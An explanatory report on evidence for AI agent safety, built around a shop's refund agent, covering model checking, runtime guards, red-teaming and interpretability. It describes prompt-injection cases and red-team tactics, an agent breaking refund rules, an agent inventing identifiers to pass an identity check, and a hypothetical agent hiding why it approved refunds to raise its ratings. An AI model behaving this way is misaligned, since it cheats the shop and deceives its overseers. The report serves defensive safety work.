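# Interpretability, formal verification and red-teaming as evidence that an AI agent is safe

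## AI agents and three kinds of evidence about their safety

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it take actions. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can pay out money, change a database record or send an email. Companies already use agents in customer support, programming and healthcare. Before a company gives an agent an important task, somebody has to judge whether the agent is safe enough to do it.

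Three technical methods produce much of the evidence for that judgement. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a description of the agent satisfies a stated rule. Red-teaming means searching for inputs or situations that make the agent behave badly. Interpretability is the study of which information and internal computations produce an AI model's behaviour. A strong result from one method can leave questions unanswered that the other two are used to investigate.

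### What an agent consists of

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that on its own only takes in text and produces more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns the model into an agent. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, the outcome comes back as new input, and the loop repeats until the task is done. An agent need not contain a language model, since chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation also run such loops.

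Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four components: the model, the instructions and guardrails it works under, the tools it can use, and the environment (where it runs and which files and systems it can reach). A well-trained model gives little protection if one of the other three is badly set up. If an attacker hides an instruction in an email that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection, the damage depends heavily on the agent's permissions. An agent that cannot send anything cannot forward the mailbox. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a flaw of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that meant a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. They conclude that trustworthiness is a property of the whole system and should not be assessed from single outputs.

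In a similar case in the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI-assisted tool for people locked out of theirs. The tool could send a password-reset link to an email address that the user supplied. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to the attorney general of Nebraska, the tool "functioned as intended", but a bug in a separate piece of code meant that nothing checked whether the address belonged to the account. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and a start date of 17 April, some six weeks before Meta noticed. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher count and reports that the attackers tricked the chatbot. If Meta's explanation is right, no examination of the language model, however thorough, would have found the fault, because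 the missing check was in other code.

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Formally, a policy π assigns a probability π(a | h) to each available action a, given the history h of everything the agent has received and done so far. π describes what the agent actually does, unlike a company's written policies, which set out what it should do. A programmer writes the policy of a rule-based system, but a language-model agent's policy exists only as the combined effect of billions of numbers set by training.

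### The refund agent

Consider an online shop with a customer-service agent that has three tools. One looks up an order. One verifies identity, by comparing details the customer gives with the account on file. The last pays a refund, and the agent may use it without waiting for a human to approve. The shop imposes two rules:

- Identity rule: the agent pays no refund before it has verified the customer's identity.
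- Entitlement rule: the agent refunds only customers who are entitled to a refund. The shop owes one for goods that arrived faulty or not as described, and none for goods that the customer broke.

Both have close parallels in the research literature. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite of simulated customer-service conversations, includes a retail agent that must authenticate every user at the start, even one who volunteers a user ID, and must get an explicit "yes" before it changes the database. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar authenticate-first rule into code with three conditions. Before the agent opens an order, an identity lookup must have succeeded, the person identified must own the order, and the order must exist. Without the ownership condition, a thief could verify his own identity and then ask about someone else's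 purchase. By Meta's own account, its bug was a missing check of much the same kind.

The identity rule is tractable because it concerns the order of actions. Anyone with a complete log of tool calls and the shop's records can tell whether the agent broke it, without knowing how the AI model works. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating which events must come before or after others.

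The entitlement rule is another matter. A customer writes that a kettle leaked from the first day. The agent has the message, perhaps a photograph, and an order record that shows the kettle was delivered and has no entry for leaks. Qi and colleagues give the mathematical name for this predicament, a partially observable decision process: the true state of the world includes whether the kettle leaked, and the agent receives only observations that bear on it. Somebody or something has to weigh the story. ("Weigh", "judge" and "decide" describe the agent's outputs here; Reid and colleagues attach the same caution to "plan", which for them implies nothing about human-like understanding.)

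*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules for three simulated agents: an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 rules that applied to the agent's conduct. Most of the 93 needed only a simple check, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other rules required judgement. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't determine what counts as asking. A developer could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but that is a cruder rule with the same purpose. Similarly, the shop could use a rule that code can check, such as refunding anything returned within 30 days, but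 it would then refund some customers who broke their own kettles.

The 74% figure is probably too high for agents in general. Hong and colleagues could calculate it only where someone had written checkable rules, and only 7 of the 80 agent-safety test suites they reviewed had any. They also had a language model generate the medical rules. For the cases they could count, they regard 74% as a lower bound, since cleverer checks might catch more.

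An AI agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its instructions. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a rule that refunds go back to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card pressed for a PayPal refund, and the agent tried to issue it. Without further protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% for conformance with the rules on tool use, and GPT-5 scored 83.7%. Both models date from 2025 and have stronger successors. Conformance rose to 100% once the researchers added a guard, software outside the model that checks each proposed action and blocks those that break a rule. The field is young, and in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for language-model agents. They gave seven of the nine principal claims the lowest grade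 of certainty because each rested on one or two studies in narrow domains.

### What a proof, an attack and a look inside can establish

Formal verification requires a formal model and a specification. The formal model is a mathematical description of the agent and its surroundings as a set of states and the transitions between them. The specification is the exact statement of the property that the agent must satisfy. In model checking, which is one type of formal verification, an algorithm examines every state that the formal model can reach. A successful proof establishes that every possible behaviour of the model satisfies the specification. No amount of testing can match this coverage, which includes sequences of events that no tester would have thought to try.

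A formal proof applies to the model M, so its guarantees "are only as good as the model" (*Towards Responsible AI*, 2025). *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what a proof depends on: the property chosen, the formal model, the assumptions, the details left out, and how well all of these match the system that actually runs. If Meta had commissioned a proof about its recovery tool, and the formal model had contained a step named "check email address" that always worked, the proof would have been mathematically correct but would have described a system that Meta was not running.

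There is also a limit to what anyone can currently put into M. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes proofs about the software around an AI model, or about the measures that contain it, as promising, but says that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that nobody has a mathematical description of these systems' behaviour adequate for proving that they are safe. For the refund agent, the practical course is to verify the guard and the payment software, and to assume that the language model might propose anything at any moment.

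Red-teaming tests the real agent, so it doesn't need M. A red-teamer might tell the refund agent that a manager has already approved the payment, claim that the identity check took place in an earlier chat, or plant an instruction in the gift note attached to an order. If the agent then sends the money, at least one behaviour of the deployed agent violates φ. This refutes any claim that the agent never does so, and if a proof supported that claim, one of the proof's premises is false. The tester cannot tell from this case alone how often the failure would occur in ordinary use or what caused it.

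Passing a finite set of tests cannot prove that an agent would pass every possible test, a point *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* makes about AI testing in general. How much this matters depends on the claim. *Position* (2026) accepts that behavioural evidence, meaning evidence from what an agent does or says, is often adequate for narrow properties such as a bound on one specific capability or the absence of demographic bias. It rejects such evidence for claims like "this model has no hidden objectives", because a model with a hidden objective and a model without one could produce identical results in every test that anyone ran.

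Interpretability can draw on internals evidence, which comes from inside the AI model. A neural network transforms its input through a long series of arithmetic steps, using numbers fixed by training, called weights. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input are called activations. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes the usual version, in which the researcher copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted one to find which parts restore the right answer.

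For the refund agent, the two inputs might be the same complaint about the same kettle, one polite and one furious. Suppose the agent refunds only the furious customer, and that copying one small group of activations from the furious case into the polite one turns the refusal into a payment. The researcher has then shown that, in this pair of cases, the decision depends on information carried by those activations, most likely the customer's tone. No log of tool calls would record this. The finding does not establish that the agent always works this way, let alone that it never breaks the entitlement rule, and a person must still decide whether dependence on tone is a fault. Sengupta and colleagues, who develop an interpretability tool of their own and favour wider use of such methods, concede that the work is laborious and that in 2025 it was not yet tractable for models with hundreds of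 billions of weights.

### Three things that go by the name of explanation

A shop that asks its supplier to explain the agent's refund decisions could receive any of three quite different things.

The shop might get a policy simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree that refunds unopened goods within 30 days and sends every other case to a human. The tree needs no separate explanation, because a reader who follows its branches knows exactly what the agent will do. Sengupta and colleagues call this intrinsic interpretability. However, a tree that small cannot process a letter about a kettle.

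An interpretability analysis of a neural network is a researcher's claim about a computation too large to read. The claim can be wrong, so researchers assess its faithfulness, or how closely it matches the actual computation. Activation patching tests the claim by changing activations inside the network. Less demanding tools estimate how much each input contributed to a decision without examining the network's internals, and they are easier to fool. Sengupta and colleagues describe an experiment on SHAP, a widely used tool of this kind, in which a model based its decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race, but SHAP attributed them to a less sensitive one, such as age.

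The shop might also get the agent's own account of its reasons. Many language models write out intermediate working, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and almost any of them will produce a justification afterwards on request. Both are output from the same network, so they are behavioural evidence, even though they read like reports of its internal workings. An agent could tell a customer "your return window has closed" when it had based its decision on the customer's tone. Sengupta and colleagues note that people often use "explainability" for any human-readable justification, whether or not it reflects the model's internal logic.

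Self-description has a related weakness as evidence of future conduct. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a simple hypothetical question with the situation it describes. In the question, a language model learns that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and has to choose a response. In the real situation, an agent would receive a disorganized mix of documents, chat messages and tool outputs. The answer to the question is poor evidence of what the agent would do with that material.

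### The question that a clean model check leaves

Suppose the shop has a guard that blocks every refund unless the identity check has succeeded for the order's owner. A model checker has examined every reachable state of the formal model and found no violation. What could interpretability still add?

Enforcing the identity rule seems to depend very little on the language model. The guard will block the payment even if the language model is confused, manipulated or malicious, provided that the formal model matches the software. Hong and colleagues want developers to move as many rules as possible into this category and spend their remaining effort on the other rules.

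The entitlement rule is in that remainder. It can enter the formal model only as a "yes" or "no" from the language model. The checker can confirm that no money leaves without a "yes", but not whether the "yes" was right, or whether it came from the evidence about the kettle or the anger in the message. Sengupta and colleagues argue that gaps like this justify making internal transparency a basic requirement, since a model can behave acceptably while relying on unsafe reasoning. *Position* agrees that behavioural tests cannot support the most serious claims, but finds interpretability too immature to fill the gap alone. A shopkeeper could reasonably object that a mistaken refund costs only the price of a kettle, and that having a human review a sample of decisions each week would be cheaper than either, though this objection weakens as a wrong "yes" becomes more harmful.

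## How an agent is model-checked and what a pass proves

The refund agent's identity rule is simple enough to check by hand, so it is a convenient first example of model checking. An engineer writes the formal model and states the property. The checker then searches the model and returns either a pass or an example of a violation.

### From a rule to a verdict

The example has one order, which belongs to Ana, and a second customer, Ben. The formal model needs to record only whom the agent has verified (nobody, Ana or Ben) and whether it has paid the refund, which gives six states. From an unpaid state, the agent can verify Ana, verify Ben or pay, and a payment ends the conversation. The model leaves out kettles, tone and the wording of messages because the identity rule does not depend on them.

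The property comes next. Linear temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including G ("at every step from now on"), F ("at some step from now on") and U ("until"). In this notation the identity rule φ is

G (paid → verified = owner)

which means that at every step, if the agent has paid, the person it verified owns the order. Formulas that look similar can mean something quite different. G (paid → F (verified = owner)) would accept an agent that pays first and checks afterwards. (¬paid) U (verified = owner) requires the check to happen eventually, so the agent would break the rule every time a customer closed the chat window without giving any details.

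Suppose a programmer writes a guard that allows the payment once the agent has verified somebody. The model checker follows every possible action from the starting state, then from each new state it reaches, until it finds no more. It reaches five of the six states. In one of them, the agent has verified Ben and paid out the refund on Ana's order, so the checker reports a violation and prints a counterexample, which is the path that leads to that state: verify Ben, pay. The path shows the programmer how the fraud works and which condition is missing. Once the guard requires that the verified person own the order, the checker reaches four states, finds that φ holds in all of them, and reports a pass.

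A guard that blocked every payment would also pass, because φ only forbids things and an agent that does nothing cannot violate it. Engineers therefore check a second property, such as whether the model contains any path on which Ana gets her money.

Six states are easy to check, but every extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, and thirty such facts give more than a billion. Model checkers can handle very large models, but not arbitrarily large ones. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems for language-model agents handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the 38 studies in their review applied model checking to realistic long tasks, such as programming jobs that take hundreds of actions.

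### When the agent's choices have probabilities

The checker has so far allowed for the language model proposing anything at all. If engineers know the agent's policy π, or have estimated it, they can also calculate how likely a violation is. The formal model is then a Markov decision process. For each state s and action a, it gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′, but it leaves the choice of action open. A fixed policy closes that gap:

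P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a)

The result is a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. An agent that relies on earlier messages fits this description only if the state includes them. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching a violation from state s. It is 1 if s is a violation and 0 if no path leads from s to one. For every other state, x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · x(s′), summed over the possible next states s′, and the checker solves these equations together.

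Suppose the refund agent has no guard and takes three turns to verify a customer. At each turn, if it has not already paid, it pays too early with probability 0.001. The risk of an early refund from the last turn onward is 0.001. From the second turn it is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001999, and from the first it is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001999 = 0.002997. This equals 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.003. A shop that handles 100,000 such conversations a year should expect roughly 300 early refunds. Probabilistic temporal logic can express a limit on this risk. The agent satisfies P ≤ 0.01 [F violation] and fails P ≤ 0.001 [F violation].

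The calculation is exact, but the 0.001 it uses is an estimate. If that estimate came from ordinary customers, the result applies only to them. A fraudster who has found a wording that works one time in five has a 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, chance of getting an early refund in three tries.

A correct guard changes T. In every state where the agent has not verified the owner, the probability that a "pay" action leads to a payment becomes zero, so that term of the sum is zero whatever π is. The risk is then zero whether the agent tries to pay early once in a thousand turns or every time. Guards are attractive because they let us prove something about the agent without describing the neural network.

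### Policies, workflows and language models

Some learned policies are small enough to analyse directly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) covers neural networks that learn by trial and error to control things such as vehicles or energy systems. Researchers have also checked such a policy for treating sepsis. The most mature tools examine one decision at a time. An engineer specifies a set of inputs, for example every sensor reading consistent with an obstacle straight ahead, and the tool either finds an input in that set for which the network chooses "forward" or proves that none exists. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network. A faster approach computes bounds on the network's output for the whole set at once. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the tool splits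 the set and tries again, and the number of splits can also grow exponentially.

Passing such a check at every step does not make a whole journey safe, because small errors can add up and take the vehicle somewhere it should not be. Checking whole trajectories requires combining the policy, a model of its environment and the temporal formula, which Marzari and colleagues describe as intractable for complex environments or long horizons.

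*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) avoids the problem of network size by treating the language model as a black box. The paper's tool describes the current state in a prompt, sends it to the model, and converts the reply into an action. It then adds to the Markov chain only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats the process for each of them. When no new states remain, Storm, a standard model checker, computes the probability of failure. One test task is a frozen lake of sixteen squares with four holes, where the agent moves in its chosen direction about a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways.

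The answer is exact for that model, that prompt and that random seed. If someone rewords the prompt, the agent has a new policy and the result no longer applies. The open-source models in the experiments also generally did worse than conventional learned policies. The method requires an agent with no memory and a finite number of states, but a refund agent's state would have to include the conversation so far, and customers can type anything. An engineer could sort messages into a few categories, such as "polite complaint" and "angry complaint", but the proof would then assume that the agent treats all messages in a category alike.

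Fixed workflows are easier to model-check. Many developers lay out an agent's steps as a graph in which the language model fills in the content of each step but cannot change the order. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that extracts these graphs from four popular development frameworks and checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule about human approval. Developers can fix these errors before customers use the agent. The tool cannot check an agent that chooses its steps as it runs, as most deployed agents do.

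### Guards in practice

For agents of that type, the check has to happen while the agent runs. Kamath and colleagues built a guard, Agent-C, that keeps a trace, which is a list of every tool call so far with its inputs and outputs, plus relevant facts from the shop's records. Developers write rules in a small language with terms such as "before", "after" and "for all", and Agent-C translates each rule into a logical formula. Whenever the language model proposes a call, a constraint solver checks whether the trace would still satisfy every formula with that call added. If it would not, Agent-C makes the model try again. With open-weight models, Agent-C can back up partway through a call and replace a single argument. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C regenerates the whole call.

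This is runtime verification, which is related to model checking but examines one run as it happens instead of all possible runs in advance. Kamath and colleagues tested it on retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench, and it reached 100% conformance with every language model they tried. Open-weight models with no guard averaged 38%. DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge the agent's outputs, raised that to 74%, and a rule-based system called AgentSpec raised it to 82%. In one test, an agent supervised by DynaGuard opened a customer's order and read out the details before identifying her.

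The 100% conformance is close to what the design guarantees, because a guard that checks every call against a formula will not let through a call that breaks it. Utility, the share of tasks completed within the rules, is more informative, since a guard could get perfect conformance by refusing everything. Utility rose from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5 and from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because Agent-C steers the agent towards a permitted call instead of only stopping the forbidden one. More than a quarter of GPT-5's tasks still failed. The guard checks only tool calls, so it can block a refund but cannot stop the agent from promising one.

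Dantas and colleagues set these results against a study that seems to show the opposite. In their summary, blocking up to 94% of unsafe actions still left under 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The study is Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, who ran two small open-weight models through 2,970 τ-bench conversations, with and without a verifier that could reject a proposed action. The 94% comes from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the retail tasks. Their results without any verifier, and with one that had the company's rules, were as follows:

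| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

In the table, safe success was close to zero without enforcement and stayed there or rose slightly with it, which does not support the statement by Dantas and colleagues that "enforcement reduces" safe success. The measurable drawback was extra computation, since the agents with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

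The verifier also differed greatly from a proved guard, because it was the same small language model with a different prompt. After three rejections in one turn, the system carried out the last rejected proposal anyway, although this was rare. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing such verifiers with program code. Their study is good evidence that a weak model supervises itself badly, and it shows that stopping an unsafe action does not complete the customer's task, but it is little evidence against Agent-C.

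Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of both the 100% conformance and the low rate of safe completion as "Very Low", which in their scheme means that larger studies would probably produce substantially different figures.

### The premises of a pass

A pass proves only that the formal model satisfies φ. To conclude that the shop is protected, someone must also show two things that the model checker does not examine: that φ captures what the shop meant, and that the formal model includes everything the deployed agent can do in its real surroundings. The second condition can fail because the model misdescribes the world or because the deployed software differs from the software in the model.

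Language models often make mistakes when they write specifications. *Planetarium* (2024) tests how well they translate plain-English planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's translations looked valid 94.4% of the time but were correct only 24.8% of the time. According to Dantas and colleagues, the best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%. These percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do, because GPT-4o is a 2024 model and the problems came from three toy domains, such as stacking blocks. Dantas and colleagues also give this finding their lowest certainty rating. Such mistakes still matter because a checker can return a pass when the formula it receives is well-formed but wrong.

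People also get specifications wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit a benchmark for verified code and found that 80 of its 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, although the benchmark's developers had accepted every one. The Agent-C paper contains a likely example. Its refund policy allows payment to a customer's existing gift card, but the published formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't require the card to exist or to belong to the customer, so unless the payment tool checks this, the proof would cover a weaker rule than the policy's.

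The natural safeguard is to have a person read the formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested how well this works in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. They showed 62 people sets of temporal-logic constraints for an agent playing capture-the-flag on a grid, and asked whether the constraints would keep the agent out of harm and let it finish its task. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve specifications, including bad ones, and those with experience of formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. Presenting the constraints in plainer words or as a decision tree did not help much. The task was artificial, and a team that has worked with a rule for months might do better. Still, a person's approval of a formula is weak evidence that the formula is right. It may be more useful to ask the shop's staff about specific cases,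 such as whether the agent should pay when Ben has proved who he is but the order is Ana's.

The match between the model and the world can fail even if the specification is perfect. In one of Sah and colleagues' conversations, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share identifying details. The agent called the identity tool with an invented name and postcode, "John Doe, 12345", and the simulated shop accepted them. A guard that requires a successful identity lookup would have been satisfied, although the agent had verified nobody. GPT-OSS-20B made up identifiers in 93.7% of its retail conversations. (An interception rate of 94% is hard to square with this, unless the verifier was mostly catching other violations.)

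Sah and colleagues propose code that rejects any identifier the agent cannot trace to earlier in the session. This would have stopped John Doe, but not a thief who types in Ana's real name and postcode. In the six-state model, the action "verify Ana" succeeds only when Ana is the customer. Whether that holds in practice depends on the shop's identity checks, so analysing the agent cannot establish it.

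The running software may also differ from what was verified. Meta's account-recovery tool lacked a check that its designers presumably believed was there. A shop might have an old administration page that can issue refunds without going through the guard, or an engineer might update the guard the week after the proof. Faults can also lie in the code beneath a verified program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error that the programmer kirancodes found by testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with random inputs. The error was in the runtime of Lean, the language in which the program and its proof were written, which the proof did not cover.

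Proof checkers occasionally accept false proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in Lean that let the company produce a short, false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers fixed the worst of the flaw within about three hours and the rest within five days. The false proof relied on an optional shortcut that requires the reader to trust Lean's compiler as well as its small core. A single command lists the assumptions behind any Lean proof, and an auditor should ask to see its output.

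### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the main objection to proving software correct was the price. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected even unreliable AI to remove this objection, because a proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid step. However many invalid proofs a language model produces, only a valid one will pass. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, wrote in May 2026 that verified code was still too expensive for most production use.

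Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software with random inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

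OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes the method in more detail. The researchers automatically converted the libraries' existing random tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail, whereas the original tests had tried only a sample of inputs. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines. The attempt also uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed. In a separate exercise, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the published standard for the format.

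Other groups have reported results of the same type:

- Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete Linux program for the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers. Because it covers the machine code that the processor runs, nobody has to trust the compiler.
- Microsoft's engineers are verifying SymCrypt, the company's core cryptographic library, in the form in which its programmers write it, according to Lean (2026), the project behind the proof language. One of them says they verify code faster than they can write it.
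- Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, describes agents that chose what to prove, wrote the specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs with almost no human labour. They found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

These results considerably strengthen one premise of a pass, that the model being checked matches the code that runs. A guard, a payment service and an identity check are ordinary programs, and it is becoming realistic to ask a supplier for proofs about their running code instead of a simplified model of it. None of this work proves anything about how a language model will behave.

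The Anthropic project also shows which specifications are easy to find. Everyone agrees that a compression library should not crash, and zlib has a published standard, but nobody has published a standard for who deserves a refund. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose firm sells verification services, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that because proofs are now easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise a software package, which led to 16 bug fixes, and they consider this an excellent way to find bugs but not a way to establish that the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but isn't immediately reassured to hear that someone has formally verified a system, because people mean such different things by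 the phrase.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than guards. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Any model check has these three parts, but this framework extends them from a handful of tool calls to physical and social consequences.

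They argue for proof because testing has limits, which matter most when an AI system is capable enough to do great harm or might behave differently when nobody is testing it. A proof would also let people use the work of an AI system they do not trust, since a simple program could check the proof.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs establish facts about symbols, while safety depends on what happens in the world. Engineers can prove things about a program because it is a precise mathematical object. Nobody has an equally precise description of a human body, a city or a conversation, and nobody could measure their starting conditions accurately enough to use one. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases or mass manipulation, depend on the systems that are hardest to model. Dickson also doubted that AI would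 close this gap in time to help. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist at Anthropic, has made the more practical objection that the programme promises far more than formal methods have ever delivered for real systems.

Proponents reply that critics attack a stronger claim than the one proponents make. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) and the original paper both present the guarantee as relative to a world model, which does not have to predict everything. Where the modellers are unsure, the model can allow for a range of outcomes, and the proof must then hold for all of them. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm is impossible. Monitors can watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch the system to a safe fallback. The work can begin with well-understood engineering problems.

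A cautious model is sound in principle, but the refund agent shows when it becomes impractical. For the identity rule, the most cautious assumption is that the language model may propose anything at any moment. The rule is still easy to enforce, because the guard can look up the one fact that matters. For the entitlement rule, the equivalent assumption is that any complaint might be false. Under that assumption, an agent can be proven never to refund an undeserving customer only if it never relies on a customer's word, which means inspecting every kettle before paying. The disagreement is therefore about how many of the harms that matter depend on a fact that software can observe, as the identity rule does. Dickson's examples suggest that few of the worst ones do. The proofs of 2026 support the proponents' hope that machines would make verification easy, but the world model is still as hard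 to write as before.

Many practitioners have a narrower aim for formal verification. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society identified and ranked priorities for securing AI. Formal verification ranked ninth among the ten most important, and frameworks for deciding what an agent has permission to do ranked third. The paper describes formal verification in terms of mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system copying data out without authorisation. Such mechanisms are much closer to the refund guard than to a model of the world.

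## When interpretability is still needed after a pass

Whether anyone needs to study the AI model after a successful model check depends mainly on what makes the property true. The guard enforces the shop's identity rule, but the entitlement rule depends on the language model's judgement.

### A decision procedure

Someone with a pass in hand can work through five questions:

1. Does verified software outside the AI model enforce the property whatever the model outputs? If it does, and the premises of the proof are secure, interpretability adds little.
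2. Does the property rest on the AI model's judgement? The proof then takes that judgement for granted, and somebody has to find out what it depends on.
3. Will real use differ from the formal model? The proof does not cover situations that the formal model leaves out. Knowing which information drives the agent's decisions helps to predict what it will do in them.
4. Is the concern something that nobody can write as a specification, such as deceptive intent? If so, a model checker has nothing to check.
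5. Has the agent failed in a way that its logs do not explain? Engineers need the cause before they can choose a remedy.

A "yes" to the first question usually ends the inquiry. If the answer to any of the others is yes, interpretability is worth considering, but the shop should still ask whether a cheaper method would give the same answer and whether any finding would change what the shop does.

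If a doubt about a premise concerns ordinary code, as it would have with Meta's recovery tool, the way to settle it is to test the code. Doubt about a premise is therefore not in itself a reason to study the AI model.

Deceptive intent is harder to rule out with formal verification. Suppose the supplier trained the refund agent on customer ratings, and the shop suspects that the agent approves doubtful claims to raise its ratings and then writes justifications that hide this. Engineers can forbid particular actions, such as refunds above £100 without a receipt, but they cannot write a formula for "the stated reason is the real one" because the formal model has no variable for the real reason. In that model, an honest agent and a deceptive one that make the same tool calls pass through the same states. The real reason matters even if every refund so far has been correct, because it affects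 what the agent will do when circumstances change or when the agent recognises that nobody is testing it.

Interpretability is more often needed to diagnose failures. A log may show that the agent approved a thief's claim, but not whether it did so because of the order number, the angry tone or an instruction hidden in the photograph. The first cause would call for a new rule for the guard, the second for retraining, and the third for a filter on incoming images.

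### Two refund policies that pass the same check

Suppose an engineer's formal model contains only one yes-or-no fact about each claim, "valid", which is "yes" whenever the customer supplies an order number. The specification is G (paid → valid). A careful policy that pays only customers who supply an order number and are entitled to a refund passes, but so does a careless policy that pays everyone who supplies an order number.

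The formal model puts customers with an order number in the same state whether or not they are entitled to a refund. A right payment and a wrong payment are therefore the same transition, and no specification written for this model can allow one and forbid the other. If 10,000 people with order numbers claim refunds and 5% of them are not entitled, the careless policy pays 500 wrong refunds. The careful policy pays none if its judgement is always right.

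A researcher could tell the policies apart by keeping the order number fixed and changing the evidence, for example by replacing a photograph of a leaking kettle with one of an intact kettle. The careless policy's decision would never change. But the shop's staff could also find the fault by reviewing refunds. If 5% of refunds are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refund, so for most shops the review is probably better value.

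The review works only if people who aren't entitled to payment are already making claims. During a pilot with a few hundred invited, honest customers, the two policies would pay the same people, so reviewing the payments could not tell the policies apart. The difference would appear only after launch, once the trick had spread, so it helps to know beforehand that the decision depends on the order number alone.

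A verification engineer can reply, with good reason, that the fault is in the formal model, which should be repaired and verified again. The engineer adds a second fact, "entitled", which can be true or false whether or not the customer supplies an order number, and changes the specification to G (paid → entitled). For the careless policy, the checker now prints a counterexample in which a customer who is not entitled to the money supplies an order number and receives it. This repair doesn't require looking inside a neural network, and the new result covers every state of the formal model instead of a few contrasting cases.

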